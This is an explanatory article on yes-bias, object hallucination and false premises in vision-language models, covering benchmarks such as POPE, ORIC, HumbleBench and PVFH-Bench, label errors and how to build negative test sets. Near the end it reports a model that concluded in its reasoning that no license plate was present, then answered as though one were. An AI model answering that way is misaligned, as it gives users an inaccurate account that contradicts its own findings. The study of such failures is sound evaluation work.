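# Yes-Bias and Overconfidence in Vision-Language Models on Questions Whose Answer Is No

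## Models that say yes to things that are not in the image

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model, takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Many of these models tend to say yes when asked about something that could plausibly be in the image but is not. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, and tried it on a photograph of a well-filled refrigerator. When asked "Is there strawberry-flavored yogurt in the fridge?", LLaVA answered yes, although the fridge held yogurt and a box of strawberries but, according to the paper, no strawberry yogurt.

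This was a negative question, meaning that the correct answer was no. Researchers use the term object hallucination for a model reporting an object that is not in the image, and yes-bias for a model answering yes more often than the questions warrant. The two often occur together, but they are different. A model can mention a nonexistent chair while describing an image, even if no one asked about chairs, and it can also tend to answer yes regardless of what the question is about.

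### From an image to a yes or a no

LLaVA has three parts: a vision encoder, a connecting layer and a language model. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connecting layer converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA, this layer was a single matrix W that converted the encoder's output Z into H = W·Z, where each column of H has as many dimensions as the vector for a word. The language model receives the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry that could come next. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all gives probabilities. For a longer answer, the model appends the entry it has chosen and repeats the step.

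Recent open models keep this design. Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025) describes Qwen3-VL as a vision encoder, a two-layer "merger" that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one, and a language model. Its main addition is that features from three depths of the encoder also feed into the first three layers of the language model. Neither design has a separate component that decides whether an object is present. The language model scores "yes" and "no" as possible next words, and those scores depend both on the image and on what the model has learned about how people usually answer such questions.

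The yes/no margin measures that competition as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If those are the only two possible answers, a margin of m gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for yes, so the margin is the log-odds of answering yes. A margin of zero means even chances, a margin of 2 means 88% for yes, and a margin of −2 means 12%. A model that always picks the higher-scoring word answers yes whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose something in the model's training adds the same positive amount to every margin. Some narrow noes become yeses, but the difference in margin between present and absent objects stays the same. The model's answers get worse even though it distinguishes present objects from absent ones as well as before.

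Most published results contain no margins, only counts of answers. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, a later LLaVA with about 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions of the form "Is there a [object] in the image?" They compared the scores for yes and no at the first position of the answer and got these counts:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
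|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,174 (hits) | 326 (misses) | 1,500 |
| Object absent | 182 (false alarms) | 1,318 (correct noes) | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,356 | 1,644 | 3,000 |

The hit rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers yes, here 1,174 of 1,500, or 78.3%. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative questions that it answers yes, here 182 of 1,500, or 12.1%. Accuracy on negative questions is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 87.9%. The yes-rate is the share of all questions that the model answers yes, whether correctly or not, here 1,356 of 3,000, or 45.2%. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measures yes-bias as the gap between the yes-rate and the true share of yes-questions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on this test, that gap is about minus 5 points,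 so the model leans slightly towards no. Its overall accuracy of 83.1% does not show this.

### The POPE study

The questions in that table come from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test that Li, Du and colleagues built in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) because they distrusted an older measure of hallucinated objects, CHAIR. CHAIR has the model write a caption and then counts the objects in it that the image does not contain. Its results depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained at least one hallucinated object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". Longer captions leave more room for mistakes. CHAIR also needs hand-written rules to find the objects in a caption. POPE avoids both problems by asking yes/no questions.

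Li and colleagues drew 500 images at random, each with more than three annotated objects, from the validation set of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. They made six questions for each image, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. In the sample data they released with their code, the questions for one photograph include "Is there a person in the image?", where the answer is yes, and "Is there a refrigerator in the image?", where it is no.

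POPE is informative because of how Li and colleagues chose its three sets of absent objects. The random split samples randomly from the kinds of object that annotators did not mark in the image. The popular split uses the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but missing from the image. The adversarial split uses the absent objects that most often occur together with the objects in the image. A typical example is a question about a refrigerator in a kitchen that has none. Each split has 1,500 questions with the answer yes and 1,500 with the answer no. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the yes-questions are the same in all three splits, so any real difference between splits must come from the no-questions.

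This design grew out of a study of captions, in which Li and colleagues had four models describe COCO images and checked which absent objects they mentioned. On average, 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 object types. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with one, and the figures for chairs and cars were similar or higher. So the models mostly invented objects one would expect to find there. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was the data used to train the models to follow visual instructions, most of which other teams had built from COCO images. They may be right, but the finding is a correlation. Objects that are common in COCO are also common in kitchens, streets and written English, so the finding doesn't show where the models learned to expect them.

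They then put the POPE questions to five models, all released in 2023, with language models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall, F1 score and yes-rate. It does not report accuracy on negative questions, but this is easy to recover. When half the questions are negative, overall accuracy is the plain average of the hit rate and the accuracy on negative questions, so the latter equals twice the accuracy minus the hit rate. For mPLUG-Owl on the random split that gives 2 × 53.30 − 99.53, or 7.1%. The last three columns of this table come from the same sum (all figures in per cent):

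| Model (2023) | Hit rate, random | Yes-rate, random | Yes-rate, adversarial | Accuracy on negative questions, random | Same, popular | Same, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 99.5 | 96.2 | 98.7 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA | 99.8 | 95.4 | 99.1 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 82.7 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 54.2 | 49.9 |
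| InstructBLIP | 93.9 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 83.5 | 68.8 | 55.4 |

Three of the five models answered yes to between 95% and 100% of all questions. Their near-perfect hit rates mean very little, since a program that always answers yes would have a hit rate of 100%. That program's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) would be 66.7, and these three models scored between 66.7 and 68.7. InstructBLIP was the best of the five, with a yes-rate not far above half on the random split, but it still wrongly answered yes to nearly 45% of the adversarial negative questions. Its hit rate barely changed between the splits, so practically all of its drop in accuracy, from 88.7% to 74.4%, came from saying yes to plausible objects that were absent.

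Li and colleagues describe their metrics incorrectly, so a reader could easily miss how poor the results on negative questions are. They write that precision and recall reflect the share of correct answers on questions whose answer is "Yes" or "No", respectively. Recall is accuracy on the yes-questions, while precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, which is not accuracy on either class of question. A reader who followed the description would take mPLUG-Owl's 99.5% recall as its accuracy on negative questions, which is 7.1%.

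Li and colleagues ran two checks on POPE that matter because later work relies on it so much. In the first, they put the question to LLaVA in four wordings and found that its F1 score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.78. They took this as evidence that the test is stable. But LLaVA answered yes to almost everything, and its four scores, from 66.7 to 68.7, were close to what a model would get by always answering yes, so their similarity is weak evidence of stability. The second check, which compared yes/no answers with captions, gives better evidence, at least for the two models it used, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, whose answers were reasonably balanced. Of the objects each model had denied in the yes/no test, InstructBLIP mentioned none of 1,303 in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned 5 of 1,445.

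Even then, a model's tendency to say yes could vary with the test. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the test using automatic image segmentation instead of human annotation, MiniGPT-4's yes-rate on the random split of COCO fell from 54.8% to 40.6%, and was 37.2% on images from another dataset, GQA. LLaVA's yes-rate stayed at 99% on both.

### What "overconfident" can mean

Li and colleagues called the three models that nearly always answered yes "over confident" and said this lowered their accuracy on negative questions. Other researchers have used the word in the same way. *VaPR* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models with pairs of better and worse answers, claims in a heading that its models "do not overconfidently say 'Yes'", and the analysis under that heading compares how often models answer yes and no. Calling a model overconfident can mean three different things, each of which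 needs different evidence.

A yes to something that is not in the image can mean that the model says yes too often, which is called yes-bias. Checking for it takes only the model's yes-rate and the share of questions whose correct answer is yes.

Yes-bias can also mean that a model is wrong more often on questions whose answer is no than on questions whose answer is yes. On a test like POPE, which has equal numbers of each, this is equivalent to answering yes too often, because the yes-rate exceeds 50% exactly when the false-alarm rate exceeds the miss rate. On tests with a different mix, a model can answer yes too often and still be wrong less often on the negative questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have the answer yes, and a model has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It answers yes 80 + 90 = 170 times, which is 70 too many, but it errs on 20% of the positive questions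 and only 10% of the negative ones. A high error rate on negative questions also doesn't prove that a model favors yes, because a model that is poor at recognizing what is in an image will make mistakes there too. Distinguishing the two requires the measures of sensitivity and criterion from signal detection theory.

The third claim is that the model is overconfident in the statistical sense, meaning that the probability it assigns to its answer being right is higher than its accuracy. The yes-rate doesn't measure this. A model that answered yes to every POPE question with 50% confidence would have the largest possible yes-bias, but its confidence would match its accuracy, which would also be 50%. Another model might split its answers evenly between yes and no, get 80% of them right and assign 99% confidence to each. It would have no yes-bias, but it would be badly overconfident, and equally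 so in its yeses and noes. Li and colleagues could not have tested calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, because that requires probabilities and they recorded only whether an answer contained the word "yes" or "no".

### Later models lean less, and not always towards yes

The 2023 figures are out of date. In 2025, Neuhaus and Hein ran 17 later open models on the original POPE questions. Averaged over the three splits, yes-rates ranged from 40.2% for PaliGemma-3B to 58.3% for a 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, and 12 of the 17 models answered yes less than half the time. Part of this lean towards no comes from labelling errors in POPE, most of which are on questions marked yes. Models are still more likely to say yes to an absent object when it is plausible. Only one of the 17 had a yes-rate above 50% on the random split, but nine did on the adversarial split.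 The InternVL2.5 model wrongly answered yes to 107 of the 1,500 negative questions on the random split and 506 of the 1,500 on the adversarial split.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, found a similar spread among nine open models, some of them newer. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL answered yes only 37% to 38.5% of the time on every split. Pixtral-12B ranged from 57% on random questions to 69.5% on adversarial ones, and Molmo2-4B from 55% to 67.5%. Each split had only 200 questions, so a difference of three or four points could be chance, but the gap between Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral is far larger. Hong and Quan's accuracy and F1 scores imply that Pixtral-12B got about 53% of the adversarial negative questions right, no better than InstructBLIP three years earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got about 98% of them right but missed a quarter of the objects that were there.

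A model that leans towards no on POPE may lean strongly towards yes on another test. Jayakumar and Thilak reported a yes-rate of 41% to 45% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, but Chan and colleagues measured yes-rates above 90% for the same model on three benchmarks where about half the answers should be yes. One of these, HallusionBench, includes optical illusions and reasoning questions. The other two, SugarCrepe and Winoground, ask whether a caption fits an image when a nearly identical caption would give the opposite answer.

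The measured bias can differ between papers even on the same split of the same test. *CAST* (2026), a paper about redirecting a model's attention within the image, reports 1,360 hits and 274 false alarms for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on the popular split, a yes-rate of 54.5%. Jayakumar and Thilak counted 1,191 hits and 112 false alarms on the same split, a yes-rate of 43.4%. The first result suggests a mild yes-bias and the second a mild no-bias, although the overall accuracies are almost identical, at 86.2% and 86.0%. Jayakumar and Thilak, who ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form, name prompt format, numerical precision and the method of reading the answer as possible sources of such gaps between papers.

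The strongest commercial models also seem to favour one answer on a different two-way question, whether a portrait is real or AI-generated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on this task. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" 86.9% of the time and recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs as real. Llama 4 Maverick recognised 98.5% of the real photographs but detected only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o. Newer models were more balanced, though Claude Fable 5 detected every generated portrait but misclassified 22.7% of the real ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol leaned 11.4 points towards "real".

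## Choosing test questions whose answer is no

How biased a model looks depends on which absent objects the questions name. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on two sets of questions about everyday photographs, where the correct answer was always no. The model answered yes to 4% of the questions when the absent objects were random and to 16% when they suited the scene. Test designers have to decide how plausible to make the absent objects and how many answers should be no, and check that those answers really are no.

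### How many of the answers should be no

In the first version of VQA, a large 2015 dataset of questions about images, the answer to questions about objects was yes far too often. The question writers were looking at the image, and people seldom ask about a clock tower unless they can see one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2017) reports that the answer was yes for 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a...". A program could score 87% on these questions by always answering yes, without looking at the image or reading the rest of the question.

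To counter answer bias, VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar photographs that have different answers. Annotators looked through photographs similar to the original for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question is "Do you see a dog?", one photograph has a dog and the other doesn't, so a model that ignores the image gets exactly one of the two right, whether it answers yes or no.

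A test with 500 yeses and 500 noes can still contain a wording that nearly always goes with yes, and a model can use that to answer without looking at the image. MME, a 2023 benchmark, has one yes-question and one no-question for every image, yet researchers later found uneven answers in it and in the newer benchmark MMStar. NaturalBench and HallusionBench both include pairs that ask the same question about two images that call for different answers, so the wording alone can't reveal both answers.

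A test set can have equal numbers of yes and no questions, even though the answers in real use are rarely split evenly. The hit rate is measured only on questions whose answer is yes and the false-alarm rate only on questions whose answer is no, so neither depends on the mix. Equal numbers give a reasonable estimate of both rates, whereas with the real proportions the rarer answer might have too few questions to measure anything. The mix does affect how far a user can trust a yes. If a model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, then 90% of its yeses are right when half the questions have the answer yes, but only 32% are right when one in twenty does. The test's builder can calculate this percentage for any other mix from the same two rates.

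### How tempting the absent thing is

*BEAF* (2024) creates questions whose answer is no by using an editing program to erase an object from a photograph and fill in the background. The model gets the same question about both versions. BEAF counts a yes before the edit and a no after it as true understanding, and the same answer both times as stubbornness. It also counts how often a model changes its answer about objects that the edit left alone. The advantage is that the rest of the scene stays the same, so a model that relies on it has no basis for changing its answer.

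Models of late 2026 still do badly on a harder version of this task. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) has 452 images from which an essential part of something has been edited out. Nine models had to say whether the part was visible, hard to see or not visible. On average they correctly chose "not visible" for only 50.6% of the edited images. These are the results for four of them, in per cent:

| Model | Correct on unedited images | Edited: "visible" | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "not visible" (correct) |
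|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 35.6 | 17.5 | 46.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1 | 39.2 | 18.1 | 42.7 |

These aren't yes/no questions, so the table doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A model that chose "hard to see" still implied that the part was there, but it might have said no if it had only two options. If the other answers stayed the same, GPT-6.1 Sol's false-alarm rate would be between 36% and 53%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's between 24% and 46%. The scores on unedited images, like the near-perfect hit rates of 2023, mean little on their own.

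All nine models missed the same 73 edited images and got the same 72 right. Repeating the test moved each model's overall rate by less than four points, but a model's two runs agreed on whether the part was missing for only 77% to 95% of the images. The overall rates are therefore fairly stable, but one answer to one image is weak evidence about a model.

Editing a photograph can leave traces that give the answer away, or bits of the object that make the answer debatable. ORIC, like POPE, uses unedited photographs and selects suitable objects to ask about. It is designed to ask questions where the scene suggests the wrong answer, so it also includes objects that are present but unexpected, like a train in an office.

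To find unexpected objects, Li, Ling and colleagues ranked the annotated objects in each COCO photograph by the area they cover. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the image, and asked whether each smaller one would also be there. If GPT-5 answered no, the object could be used in a question whose answer is yes. For questions whose answer is no, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They found the most similar other photograph, scored the name of each object absent from the original against that second photograph, and chose the highest-scoring objects. For example, if the original shows a kitchen without an oven and the similar photograph shows a kitchen with one, "oven" is likely to be chosen.

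The result was 1,000 yes-questions and 1,000 negative questions, which they put to 18 models in four wordings each. This table gives the averages in per cent, with each model's yes-rate on POPE in the last column:

| Model | Yes-questions right | Negative questions right | Yes-rate | Yes-rate on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu-8B | 99.5 | 0.9 | 99.3 | 95.7 |
| Chameleon-7B | 99.4 | 0.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
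| BLIP-3 | 51.2 | 48.5 | 81.5 | 80.3 |
| EVE-7B-HD | 83.0 | 29.9 | 76.5 | 61.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 93.1 | 54.4 | 69.3 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 81.5 | 67.6 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 81.7 | 68.8 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6 | 84.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 71.6 | 82.4 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.9 | 86.6 | 42.1 | 44.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 58.9 | 77.2 | 40.9 | 44.4 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 59.5 | 83.4 | 38.0 | 43.6 |
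| Kimi-VL-A3B | 56.7 | 87.8 | 34.5 | 41.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 54.1 | 86.6 | 33.8 | 39.8 |
| Emu3-Chat | 49.2 | 82.4 | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| VILA1.5-13B | 41.4 | 83.5 | 29.0 | 36.8 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 38.3 | 91.6 | 23.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper reports 88.6% accuracy for GPT-5 on questions whose answer is no, but the model's overall accuracy and yes-rate both imply the 86.6% shown here. BLIP-3's reported yes-rate doesn't match its accuracies, which imply a yes-rate of about 51%.

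ORIC's questions exaggerate the bias a model already has, whether towards yes or no. Of the other 17 models, 11 answered yes less than half the time, and 15 had yes-rates further from 50% on ORIC than on POPE. The remaining two, Chameleon and Llama, already gave the same answer nearly every time. This makes sense because ORIC makes both kinds of question harder. Objects that are present but unexpected produce more misses, which lower the yes-rate, and objects that are expected but absent produce more false alarms, which raise it. The yes-rate reflects only the balance between the two, so GPT-5's fell slightly even though it said yes to absent objects more often.

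To isolate the effect of temptation, Li, Ling and colleagues kept the yes-questions random and compared absent objects chosen at random with ones chosen using CLIP. With the CLIP-chosen objects, accuracy on negative questions fell from 97.2% to 83.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 97.8% to 81.8% for InternVL3-9B and from 96.1% to 84.5% for GPT-5. It fell furthest, from 85.5% to 53.1%, for Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever objects a user names. The detector doesn't hold conversations, so a habit of agreeing with the user can't explain all of the difficulty, and some of the absent objects may look as if they are there.

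ORIC's yes-questions are harder to interpret because the objects chosen for them tend to be smaller and therefore harder to see. Small objects make up 45% of those in ORIC and 28% of those in POPE. Size doesn't fully explain the difficulty, though, since GPT-5 found 94% of the large objects in POPE but only 84% of those in ORIC.

Li, Ling and colleagues also used their method to make 300 yes-questions and 300 negative questions for training, using other COCO photographs. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on these by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question and was rewarded for correct answers in the required format. Its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.8% on ORIC's negative questions and from 74.6% to 75.9% on yes-questions. Its yes-rate, already too low at 44.9%, fell to 43.1%. The model was also tested on 200 questions each from AMBER and HallusionBench, where its F1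 score rose by 3.0 and 0.4 points respectively. With so few questions, even the 3.0-point gain could be due to chance.

Asking about several images at once makes things harder in another way. Min, Kim and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, built MIOH, which has 3,484 multiple-choice questions, some of them about whether any or all of a group of images contain an object. Its hard negatives are images that lack the object but contain things that usually appear with it, or that CLIP confuses with images of it. These are the scores on the questions about existence, in per cent:

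| Model | Easy | Tempting absent objects | Small or hidden objects | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 78.0 | 23.0 | 51.8 | 28.7 |
| Average of all models | 62.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.0 |

Tempting questions lowered the two strongest models' scores by less than three points, while adding images lowered them by 36 and 27 points. Some loss is expected, because a model with a 3% false-alarm rate on single images would report an absent object in at least one of eight images 22% of the time if its errors were independent. But Min and colleagues also had models answer about each image separately and then combined the answers, and every model they compared did better that way, so handling the images together causes additional errors. A builder who wants to measure yes-bias should start with single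 images, because a poor score on a group could come from yes-bias or from difficulty handling several images together.

A different approach is to give the model several wrong options and let it reject them all. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 questions about objects, their properties and their relations. Each question has five options, the last of which is always "None of the above". The best of the 19 open models tested, GLM-4.1V-Thinking-9B, got 73.5% right, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 72.2%. Tong and colleagues then removed any correct answer from the first four options, so that "None of the above" was always right. GLM-4.1V-Thinking's score dropped to 0.06% and Qwen2.5-VL's to 28.9%, and several models never chose "None of the above".

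The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 20%, but deleting an option leaves four, so chance on those questions is 25%, and Qwen2.5-VL scored barely above that. Qwen2.5-VL can choose "None of the above", and did so 90.5% of the time when random noise replaced the images. With a real photograph and some plausible wrong answers, it usually chose one of the wrong answers. GLM-4.1V-Thinking's near-zero score is harder to explain, because "None of the above" always comes last, and a model could be avoiding it because of either its meaning or its position. Moving the option around would separate the two. Cambrian-8B had the highest score on the altered test, 60.7%, and the lowest on the normal one. If the same answer is always right, a model can do well just by favouring it, so a test of rejection also needs questions where one of the other options is correct.

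### Whether the labels are right

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, and many of them are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people look at all 500 images again and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or a matter of definition. They found these shares of wrong and ambiguous labels:

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (same questions in every split) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
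| No, random split | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular split | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial split | 2.2% | 7.3% |

When annotators wrongly answered yes, they had often mistaken an object for a similar-looking one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle or parsley for broccoli. When they wrongly answered no, they had overlooked people in the background and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. One ambiguous case was whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

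The table also shows that tempting questions are more likely to have faulty labels. The label was wrong or ambiguous for 9.5% of the adversarial negative questions, compared with 1.6% of the random ones. An object that usually appears in such a scene is also more likely to be there unnoticed. ORIC could have the same problem, because it also takes its labels from COCO. Li, Ling and colleagues checked 150 of its yes-questions and 150 of its negative ones and found three faulty questions of each kind, or 2%. That rate is reassuringly low, but three in 150 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and their check had no separate category for ambiguous objects.

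Correcting the labels changes which models score best. Neuhaus and Hein flipped the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. By average F1 score, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth and InternVL2.5-8B from fourth to twelfth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second and PaliGemma2-3B from fourteenth to fourth. The original scores were close together, between 85.7% and 90.1%, so small changes could reorder the models. The wrong yes-labels had favoured models that say yes readily. For example, calling a scooter a motorcycle counted as correct, and the right answer, no, counted as a miss.

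They had also hidden some of the hardest negative questions. On the random split, the correct answers to about 140 questions changed from yes to no, and most models' false alarms nearly doubled. InternVL2.5-26B's false alarms rose from 60 to 111, so it must have answered yes to at least 51 of those 140 questions, or about 36%. Its false-alarm rate on the original random negative questions was 4%.

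Most of these models had seemed to lean towards no, but the corrections reverse this. With the corrected labels, yes is the right answer to only about 43% of the questions, and 11 of the 17 models answer yes more often than they should. For a few of them the excess is a percentage point or less, but the apparent preference for no came largely from bad labels.

Label errors matter most in studies of a model's confident mistakes, because such mistakes are rare and wrong labels make up a larger share of them. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong, regardless of how the model answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, label errors account for about 14% of its apparent mistakes. If it is right 98% of the time, as it might be on its most confident answers, they account for 67%. For accuracy a and label error rate e, the fraction is ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)).

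Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SpecLook*, found that many of their system's apparent errors on POPE came from wrong labels. In their system, a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answers first. If it is confident enough and doesn't propose a part of the image to enlarge, the system accepts its answer without using a larger model. The system accepted 3,899 answers this way on POPE, and 234 of them were wrong according to the original labels. When Ding and Zhang checked those 234 against Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were about ambiguous objects, and 56 were still wrong. The corrected labels raised the measured accuracy of the accepted answers from 94.0% to 98.0%.

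This doesn't mean that three quarters of all confident false alarms (confident yeses to absent objects) are label errors. Of the 3,899 accepted answers, 3,491 said that the object was absent, and a no can only count as wrong on a question labelled yes, where POPE's labels are worst. Label errors should be less common among confident false alarms, though more common on the adversarial split than on the random one.

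Bad labels can also make a confidence score look worse than it is. Ding and Zhang measured how well several scores separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. A score from an earlier system, SpecEyes, got 44.4% with the original labels and 55.5% with the corrected ones. Their own score went from 80.5% to 89.6%.

### Putting a negative set together

These steps produce a set of negative questions that can be used to measure yes-bias:

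1. Choose photographs like those the model will see in use, and one fixed wording. Decide in advance what counts as each object, including toys, pictures of it and parts of it.
2. For each photograph, choose some absent objects at random and some that suit the scene. Keep the two groups separate, because the difference between them shows how much the scene misleads the model.
3. For every negative question, find a similar photograph in which the same object is present, and ask the same question about it. Match the size of the objects as far as possible.
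4. Have two people answer every question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", without seeing the original label or any model's answer. Let them settle disagreements together, and drop whatever stays unclear. Allow for losses, especially with questions written by a model: Tong and colleagues deleted 45% of the questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for HumbleBench and corrected another 11%.
5. Run several models and look again at the questions that most of them get wrong, along with a random sample of those they get right. Checking only the apparent mistakes would raise the models' scores, because it would never find a wrong label that happened to match their answers.
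6. Make the set large enough for the difference you want to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points with 200 negative questions and 2 points with 1,000. Several questions about one photograph count for less than the same number about different ones, so calculate the margin by photograph.
7. Report the hit rate, and the false-alarm rate for each group of absent objects, before combining anything into a single score.

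## Testing questions that take an absent thing for granted

Suppose a photograph shows a chair but no dog. The question "Is there a dog?" can be answered correctly with "no." But "Is the dog to the left or the right of the chair?" takes the dog for granted, so both of the answers it offers are wrong. The right response is to reject the premise, for example by saying that the picture contains no dog.

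A model can correctly say that an image contains no dog, then name a side when asked which side of the chair the dog is on, even though both answers depend on whether the dog is there. Tests like POPE can't detect this error because they ask only whether an object is present. Counting yeses and noes doesn't help either, because many questions that assume an absent object don't call for a yes or no. Even when one does, as in "Is the dog asleep?", a bare "no" suggests that there is a dog and it is awake, so the scorer has to read the whole answer.

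### Questions answered "none" or "nowhere"

Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) presented an early test of this kind in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had an answer like "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". To get more, they gave ChatGPT the caption and object labels of a photograph, had it name objects that were not mentioned, and had it reword a template question around each one. Three annotators checked 150 of the resulting questions and judged about 92% valid. When ChatGPT wrote questions in a single step, only about half were valid. Some of the invalid ones asked about objects that were in the image, and others named no object.

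Lovenia and colleagues reported that none of the ten models they tested got even 10% of these questions right. The best, GIT, scored 9.5%, compared with 41.0% on ordinary questions. But an answer counted only if it matched the reference word exactly. Under a looser rule that accepted any of eight negative words, GIT scored 17.9%. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that neither rule accepts "There is no spoon in the picture" as an answer to "Where is the spoon in the picture?" The scores therefore understate how often the models rejected the premise, especially if they answered in full sentences.

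Models fine-tuned for answering questions about images did better on "How many...?" and "Who...?" than on questions about colors, objects or locations. Lovenia and colleagues suggest that this is because questions about counts and people have few possible answers in the training data. The wording may matter too. "What color is the dog?" presupposes a dog, but "How many dogs are there?" hardly does, since zero is an ordinary answer.

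### Asking about the same absent object both ways

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, compared the two kinds of question directly. For each of 258 COCO photographs, they had Qwen3.5-Plus name a clearly visible object and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Each photograph then got four questions:

- whether the newspaper is in the image (yes)
- whether the magazine is in the image (no)
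- a spatial question about some other absent object
- a spatial question about the magazine.

The spatial questions come from eight templates. Some compare the absent object with the visible one by position, distance or size. Others ask where the absent object is in the frame, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?"

Another model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judges the answers from the text alone, without the image. On spatial questions, it marks an answer wrong if it picks one of the options or consists of a bare yes or no. It marks an answer right if it says the object isn't there or declines to choose for that reason. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent, with the last column showing models that also have a reasoning mode:

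| Model | Lookalike, existence asked | Other absent object, presupposed | Lookalike, presupposed | Same, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8 | 93.8 | 74.8 | 36.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 82.6 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 88.4 | 58.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6 | 81.4 | 58.1 | 40.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.2 | 86.0 | 51.2 | |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 76.4 | 86.4 | 46.9 | |
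| Seed-2.0-Mini | 79.5 | 76.7 | 45.0 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.1 | 60.1 | 28.3 | |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.6 | 44.2 | 19.0 | |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 19.4 | 1.9 | |

On average, the models correctly denied the lookalike 78% of the time when asked whether it was there, but rejected it only 44% of the time when the question took it for granted. They rejected 73% of other absent objects that the question took for granted, so presupposition alone doesn't explain the drop. Most models did badly only when the question assumed the lookalike was there, but the Gemma models also had trouble when it assumed other absent objects were.

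Reasoning lowered the average score on presupposed lookalikes from 60.9% to 40.2% across the five models with a reasoning mode. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors were on photographs where the same model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked whether it was there. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the image contained no license plate. It then considered which nearby sign the user might mean, and answered that the license plate was to the right of the street sign.

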